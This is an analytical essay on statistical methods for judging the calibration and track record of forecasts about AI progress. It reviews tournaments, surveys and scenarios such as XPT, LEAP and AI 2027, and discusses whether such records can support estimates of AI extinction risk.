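The evaluator can't estimate ρ from the outcomes if all the questions share one cause, because he has seen that cause turn out only one way. He can instead ask the forecaster for her probabilities under different scenarios. In the earlier example, fast and slow AI progress were equally likely and gave each event a 90% and a 30% chance respectively. The variance of that chance across the scenarios is 0.09, and the total variance of each outcome is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. ρ is the ratio of these variances, 0.375, so no number of such questions is worth more than 2.7 independent ones.

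If the shared causes affect only questions within the same group, the record is more informative. Survey statisticians use the same formula with the average group size, m, in place of n, and call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. With 50 questions in five unrelated groups of ten and ρ = 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 3.7, so the record is as informative as about 14 independent questions and the standard error is 0.12. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that even weak correlation matters in large groups. With 25 test prompts per group and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

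The same paper warns that the design effect corrects only the variance, so using the effective sample size as if it were a real count is a rough approximation. When fifty questions share one strong cause, the fraction that resolve yes is rarely near the forecast, so they don't behave like three coin tosses.

The formula can also mislead when outcomes are negatively correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a separate question about each of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is certain to be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one question in 100 must resolve "yes". The correlation between any two outcomes is −1/99, which makes the effective sample size infinite. This is only because the frequency is known in advance, so the record provides no evidence about the forecaster. Someone who gave 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual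 pope, would look worse calibrated despite knowing more.

### Resampling whole groups

A second method estimates the uncertainty from the differences between groups, without needing a value for ρ. Suppose the invented record divides into five groups of ten questions.

| Group | Events that happened | Gap from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 of 10 | +20 points |
| Mathematics | 8 of 10 | +10 points |
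| Robotics | 5 of 10 | −20 points |
| Investment | 3 of 10 | −40 points |
| Regulation | 2 of 10 | −50 points |

The evaluator draws five group gaps at random, with replacement, and averages them. He repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages run from −40 to +8 points, which includes zero, so the record is compatible with good calibration. If he had resampled the 50 questions individually, the range would have been about −30 to −2 points, and he would have concluded that the forecaster was overconfident. The software described in *evalci* (2026), which compares language models, resamples whole groups for this reason.

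He could also calculate a clustered standard error, which adds up the errors within each group before squaring them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), this made standard errors on real AI benchmarks up to three times as large.

Both methods need many groups. Suppose there are three groups, the forecaster is calibrated, and each group's gap is equally likely to be positive or negative. All three gaps will have the same sign one time in four. When they do, every resampled average has that sign too, so the 95% range excludes zero and the evaluator wrongly rejects the forecaster. This error therefore happens at least 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With two groups, it happens at least half the time. Resampling also can't include kinds of outcomes that no group experienced, such as a slowdown in AI.

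Five groups are still too few. A common small-sample correction, based on the Student t distribution, widens the range in the example to between −54 and +22 points. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

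Few records of AI forecasts have 50 groups of questions, and the groups must also be independent. If the general speed of AI progress affects both programming and investment, questions about the two belong in one group, and the evaluator may be left with only one or two groups. The evaluator should then report the result for a range of plausible values of ρ instead of resampling.

### Betting against the forecaster

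Some tests need no independence at all. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, treat a test as a series of bets against the forecaster. A simple version for yes-or-no questions starts with a stake of 1. After each outcome, the evaluator multiplies the stake by

$$1+\lambda(y-p)$$

where p is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the size and direction of the bet. A positive λ bets that events will happen more often than forecast, and a negative λ bets that they will happen less often. He must choose λ before each outcome, and small enough that the stake can't become negative.

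If p is the right probability given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of y − p is zero, as in Dawid's proof, so the expected stake after each bet equals the stake before it. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. If the evaluator stops betting as soon as it reaches 20, his expected final stake is still at most 1, but a chance above 1/20 of ending with at least 20 would make it larger than 1. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however the outcomes depend on one another.

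If p = 0.3 and λ = 1, each "yes" in the test multiplies the stake by 1.7 and each "no" by 0.7.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stake | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 16.9 | 28.7 |

After seven "yes" outcomes and one "no", the stake is about 29, so the evaluator can reject the forecasts at the 5% level. He didn't have to decide in advance how many questions to wait for. With an ordinary test, stopping when the results look bad would make false alarms more common.

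This test gives weaker evidence than one that assumes independence. If the forecasts were calibrated, the chance of the stake reaching 29 would be at most about 3.5%, whereas eight independent events with a 30% chance would produce at least seven "yes" outcomes only 0.13% of the time. The evaluator also had to guess the direction of the error. If he had split his stake between λ = 1 and λ = −1, he would have ended with about 14, which is not enough to reject calibration.

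The guarantee holds only if each p reflects the outcomes already seen. In the earlier example, ten events all happen or all fail together, each with a 60% chance. If the evaluator bets against the initial forecasts in sequence with λ = 1, and all ten events happen, his stake reaches 29. He would therefore have a 60% chance of rejecting a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right. He should have used her updated forecasts, which would have risen to 100% after the first "yes".

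To test the original forecasts, he can make one bet on the whole group, using the average of y − p. Correlation within the group doesn't matter, because the average still has an expected value of zero. When all ten events happen, the stake rises only to 1.4. In the invented record of 50 questions, a bet with λ = −1 on each question would raise the stake to 13. Five bets, one on each group, raise it only to 1.8, assuming that each group closes before she makes her forecasts for the next.

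One group therefore cannot refute a forecaster on its own unless her probabilities were extreme. If she gave 30% to every question and all of them happened, the largest stake any permitted λ could produce is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This limit is reasonable because a single shared cause with a 30% chance would have produced the same record.

Overlapping forecasts need a similar adjustment. If someone forecasts an AI indicator twelve months ahead every month, she makes eleven more forecasts before she learns the outcome of the first. Arnold and colleagues divide such forecasts into twelve series, one for each calendar month, multiply the bets within each series and average the twelve stakes. If the evaluator wants to be able to stop at any time, this average must reach about 135 instead of 20. Five-year forecasts made once a year form five series. After 25 forecasts, each series has only five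 outcomes, and even if every forecast had been 30% and every event had happened, the average stake with λ = 1 would be only 14.

Arnold and colleagues designed their tests mainly for forecasts of quantities such as temperature. They record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each actual value falls. If the forecaster is calibrated, every percentile is equally likely, so the evaluator bets that the percentiles will cluster, as they would at both ends if the forecaster's ranges were too narrow. This version suits monthly forecasts of an AI indicator better than questions about first events.

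### Comparing two forecasters

A calibration test can't show which of two forecasters is better. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use similar bets to test whether one forecaster's scores are better than another's on the same questions. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, calculate a range for the average difference in scores, and this range remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. Neither method needs assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

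Even a long record of forecasts about rare events may contain little evidence. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that the real sample size for forecasts of extreme values is the number of times an extreme value occurred. Similarly, if someone gave each of 200 possible AI accidents a 1% chance and two happened, her record provides an amount of evidence closer to two observations than to 200.

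A shared cause can also put a reckless forecaster at the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a hidden coin that determines whether a long series of tosses will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster honestly gives heads 50% on every toss, a second always says 67%, and a third always says 33%. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so higher is better.

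| Forecast for heads | Mostly heads | Mostly tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the other two has guessed the hidden coin correctly. Someone who assumes that AI progress will be fast on every question makes the same kind of bet. Paleka and colleagues recommend comparing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each, so that one lucky guess helps in only one period. Comparing five-year AI forecasts this way takes decades, because each period lasts five years.

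### Checking forecasts before the outcomes arrive

An evaluator can test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other without waiting for outcomes. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that an AI system will prove a certain theorem by 2030, and a 50% chance that a journal will publish the proof by 2031 if it does. The chance of both must then be 20%. If she says 30%, at least one of her three numbers is wrong, and someone could guarantee a profit with the right combination of bets against her.

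Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into automatic tests and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke even this rule in more than half of the pairs, counting only violations at least about as large as giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election.

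The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had already resolved. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule about conditional probabilities, as in the theorem example, had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so more consistent models tended to be more accurate. For violations of the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. The comparison included only a few models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

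The team adjusted one model's probabilities to remove contradictions between its answers to related questions. The adjusted answers followed the chosen consistency rules better, but they didn't reliably follow other rules or predict outcomes better. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Consistency checks can expose careless forecasts about 2030 today, but passing them is weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

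Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to work hard and report honestly, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself, since their forecasts will converge on it.

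In their first experiment, the researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions, with prizes awarded for accuracy, for matching a panel of expert forecasters, or by lottery. Median forecasts were about equally accurate in the first two conditions, and more accurate than in the third. When the researchers scored the full ranges, people rewarded for matching the experts did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy. Despite the many participants, the experiment had only ten outcomes to score, and five of them were about COVID-19. It also tested only short-term forecasts, while rewarding people for matching experts is meant for questions that nobody can check for years.

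A second study shows that two groups of forecasters can agree and still both be far too low. It asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters how 13 policies would change the number of US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

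People can also earn the reward without believing what they report. If everyone expects everyone else to give the first number from a web search, giving that number earns the reward. Someone with private information has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the other team lacks it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, hiding who is on the other team, and including people known to work hard. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was small.

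For AI, the main danger is that both groups share a mistaken assumption. If all the forecasters rely on the same trend in time horizons, they can predict one another very well and still be wrong about 2035. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for forecasts of catastrophes, where feedback on accuracy is slow. They think it would be valuable even if the gains in knowledge were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

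## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Those tests work only on precise forecasts that include probabilities and whose target dates have passed. People have predicted the future of AI since the 1950s, but hardly any collection of predictions from before 2021 meets these conditions.

### Predictions before 2021

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates varied widely and looked much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. These findings are a reason not to trust a date just because an expert named it. The review couldn't establish how often such predictions fail, because many of the dates had not yet passed.

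Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts of technology in general succeeded less often than random guesses. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that he commissioned a follow-up study by Mullins for a grantmaking organisation, but found it difficult to learn much from either study.

Forecasts are hard to score when nobody knows how often a random guess would be right. When Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, a guess had a one-in-three chance. But in 1964 someone forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody listed the alternatives. Guessing therefore has no obvious success rate, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the rates that the two studies used. Another forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and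 it is unclear whether a chess program that beat the world champion but could do nothing else would count.

The early forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Many had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts.

Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, and some of his questions looked 25 years ahead. But when he published his results in 2005, most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score covered only three to five years. People often cite these results as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen less far towards chance than he had expected from that claim.

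### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave each prediction as a probability distribution.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
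| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, AI systems had almost reached the 52% that the forecasters expected for 2025.

The size of the miss on MATH depended on a coincidence, though. Researchers published the record score on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecasters would have overestimated progress. When a benchmark improves in jumps, the error in a forecast for a single date is a noisy measure of how well the forecaster understood the trend.

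The forecasters also had little incentive, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how wide their ranges could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, an experienced forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50% by 2026, and the score passed 50% in 2022.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar to his and did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters answered the same questions up to a month later, so they had more information. They did well on MATH, but their median for MMLU was around 72.5%, and the actual score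 was far outside their range.

That makes Hypermind the least accurate of the three, but there is very little evidence for this ranking. Both record scores came from GPT-4 or a fine-tuned version of it, so anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was likely to forecast too low on both questions.

Steinhardt also ranked AI experts above generalist forecasters in another tournament. This comparison was weaker because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts against newer Metaculus forecasts instead of outcomes. The tournament's organisers have since compared the two groups directly.

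### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, who were either experts on a subject such as AI or climate change, or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the outcomes concerned what AI systems could do, and both groups had thought all four unlikely.

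| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the three scores, these percentages are presumably the chances of a score at least that high, so a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%.

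The four outcomes all depended on progress in language models, so we can't treat them as independent and multiply the superforecasters' probabilities, which would give about 1 in 32,000. If those probabilities were right, the chance of at least one result as surprising as the olympiad gold was at most four times 2.3%, or 9.2%, however closely the outcomes were connected. The same calculation gives 34% for the experts. The record is therefore some evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI in 2022, but very little against the experts'.

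The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Adjusting all their forecasts toward faster progress would therefore have improved the ones about AI, where they had expected too little, but made the ones about climate technology worse.

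Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group's members beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median probably beat the no-change forecast, but there was no such evidence that it beat the trend. If an indicator has a usable record, forecasters should therefore start from its trend and depart from it only for a specific reason.

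### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Near the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Of the 421 people who responded, most came through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

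| Indicator | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
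| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021, and they did not all miss in the same direction. But they covered only a year, and some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

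SWE-bench was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that errors in the benchmark explained this, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. Flawed problems may therefore explain some of the forecasters' error.

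The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting value was several months out of date, but that explains only part of the gap. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. The companies' actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

Respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. But one company made all three decisions, so the score is little evidence about the respondents' judgement.

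The Forecasting Research Institute runs an expert panel called LEAP. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

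A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved a different problem, three in total. An AI system with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best score from many systems. The site also adds new problem sets, on which later systems may score lower, but the answer to the forecasting question can no longer fall below 33%. The experts' median does look too low, but a forecaster should treat such a question as one about the highest of several noisy scores, which will usually exceed the best system's true success rate.

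In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

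The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. Extending the faster trend since 2023 would have given a forecast of about 5.8 hours. The experts' median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. On the faster trend, the horizon would grow from Mythos's 3.1 hours to eight hours in about six months.

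LEAP compared forecasts with results on two questions before either deadline. Both questions asked for the highest value reached by a certain date, so an early result could show only that a forecast was too low. Early reports from any panel that asks such questions will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than its final record.

### Scenarios that people graded afterwards

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes rapid progress leading to superhuman AI within a few years, but it is not quite a forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Because the story attaches no probabilities to its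 events, nobody can check its calibration.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, scored indicators by their pace relative to the AI 2027 scenario, so one that moved half as fast as predicted scored 0.5. It found that progress by the end of 2025 was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Only 15 predictions were numerical and seven of them were about compute, so the team averaged the results by category to keep compute from dominating. Without the categories, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The reason for using categories is sensible, but the people who wrote the scenario also chose how to grade it, and the choice makes a large difference.

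The individual results vary even more. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's originally published curve, which contained an error.

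The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a grader attributes this mostly to a change in the starting value. The team wrote the scenario before METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The team later lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting value. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its original estimate was too high. The score therefore mainly reflects an error in the starting value and is a poor measure of how fast the speed-up was increasing. The grader also notes in that comment that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

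If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects growth in compute and staff to slow, which would shift the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations extrapolate several years ahead from a ratio based on nine months of data.

The time horizon will be a harder test. At the scenario's pace, the project's model puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The estimate for Mythos in May was 3.1 hours, so the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months. At METR's rate since 2023, that would take almost two years. The expert panel's median forecast for the same question was 3.4 hours. It is quite possible that 3.4 hours will prove too low and 120 hours far too high.

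Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a longer track record because he wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) judged 35 of its predictions.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% to 44% as the scenario looked further ahead. This is still impressive for a story written so early, but only one person graded the predictions. We also don't know how many of them a well-informed person would have made anyway, a problem Muehlhauser found in older forecasts, so we can't tell how much foresight the 19 correct ones required.

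The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. That central prediction had not yet come due when *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed the essay. The scorecard rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade in importance.

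### Indicators and events

People often suspect that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks and overestimate what it will do in the world. A forecaster could make both mistakes if she underestimated how fast scores would rise and how much a real-world event requires besides a high score.

The record only partly supports this idea. Several events came earlier than people expected. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, AI first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in mid-2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in late 2022. The olympiad gold also came much earlier than the XPT participants expected.

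Other events came later than predicted or not at all. The 2021 scenario predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several bold forecasts that failed. One person offered to bet up to $100,000 that a particular project would have AGI by the end of 2025. Another gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. None did, though one failure can't show that the 60% estimate was wrong.

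These examples come from different people, and the boldest forecasts attract the most attention, so they can't show whether the same forecaster makes opposite errors on indicators and events. The XPT can help a little because the same participants answered both kinds of question. They underestimated the three benchmark scores and expected the olympiad gold later than it came. In the AI Digest survey, the median was too low for some benchmarks and for revenue, which measures AI's effect in the world. The respondents overestimated public concern about AI, but that question concerns opinion polls as much as technology.

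The kind of event seems to matter more. An olympiad or a game of Diplomacy tests a narrow skill under fixed rules, and companies can train systems for it. AGI requires many abilities, and effective propaganda depends on how people react. This distinction fits the cases here, but someone who already knew the outcomes could easily have found another that fits equally well.

Individual forecasters who check their predictions early can also get the wrong impression. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions he made that January. By March his forecast for METR's 50% time horizon looked too low. He had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. He later decided that this prediction had failed too, then found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed. He scored his predictions five months before the end of the year, so the events he said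 would happen could still happen in time.

These exercises also cover the same few years, and their results largely share one cause. MATH is in both Steinhardt's results and the XPT, and the olympiad tests a closely related skill. SWE-bench is in both the AI Digest survey and the grading of *AI 2027*, so the overestimate of its progress in 2025 is counted twice. If AI questions are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example of fast and slow progress, even hundreds of them carry about as much information as three independent ones. That is enough to show that many forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected too little from language models, but not to provide a reliable correction factor for 2030, and forecasters in 2025 had already corrected most of the underestimate on benchmarks.

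In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass several specified tests, would arrive in April 2027. By July 2026, the median had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, during a year when LEAP's experts were underestimating benchmark scores.

Most of this change could have happened without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If the event had the same chance of happening every month, and eleven months passed without it, the median would still be 20 months away, in March 2028. Only the remaining five months of the shift need another explanation, such as new forecasters joining or people noticing how demanding the tests are.

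The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025 but had become slightly shorter again by August 2026, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026 expected, on average, a greater impact from AI by 2040 the second time. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

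The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The same groups gave the olympiad gold 2.3% and 8.6%, and the 2030 result will test their forecasts about general AI.

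## Whether a track record supports a forecast of an unprecedented event

XPT participants also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Governments have to decide what to do before that question resolves, and nobody could score the forecasts if extinction occurred. Anyone who uses these estimates today has to judge them partly by how well the forecasters did on other questions.

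### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or her own track record, but they think all three fail for these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using past frequencies because human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% if it used different data, which is good enough for selling insurance. A country leaving the euro has no precedent, but Philip Tetlock points out that it can be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For AI extinction,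 people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which suggests they are right that these classes do little to narrow the estimate.

A theory can support a forecast of an event that has no precedent. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Their estimate of the probability of such an impact is therefore reasonably well founded. Nobody has found a similar relationship between small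 AI accidents and large ones. Some models estimate when AGI will be affordable by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, and in XPT their judgements differed enormously.

| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
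|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' 75th percentile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th percentile. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were supposed to talk to each other and converge on good predictions. They spent months on it and could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

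Despite this disagreement, some participants could have had good reasons for their estimates, but a government needs a way to tell which participants to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked whether people who did better on the 38 resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. The test could easily have missed a real connection, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and the groups of participants were almost equally accurate. But its results give no support for picking a side based on these records.

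Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we must trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters did better than subject experts. The resolved questions have since weakened that argument, because the experts did about as well as the superforecasters overall and were less surprised by the four AI results.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. More generally, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events. These reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from them how far to lower any particular estimate, and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

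Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly political. They object when a government restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, because of a number that it can't justify to people who reasonably disagree. They don't object to companies or academics using these forecasts. A commenter on the essay added that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, they can compare it with the risk if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development.

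### How many questions would expose an exaggerated risk

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction from AI a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record wouldn't show which of them to trust. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F and G would each have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

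F can only do better on events with a true probability p below G's minimum, ε = 0.01. On these, F's expected advantage in the logarithmic score is approximately

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + \varepsilon - p$$

Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, this comes to ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question.

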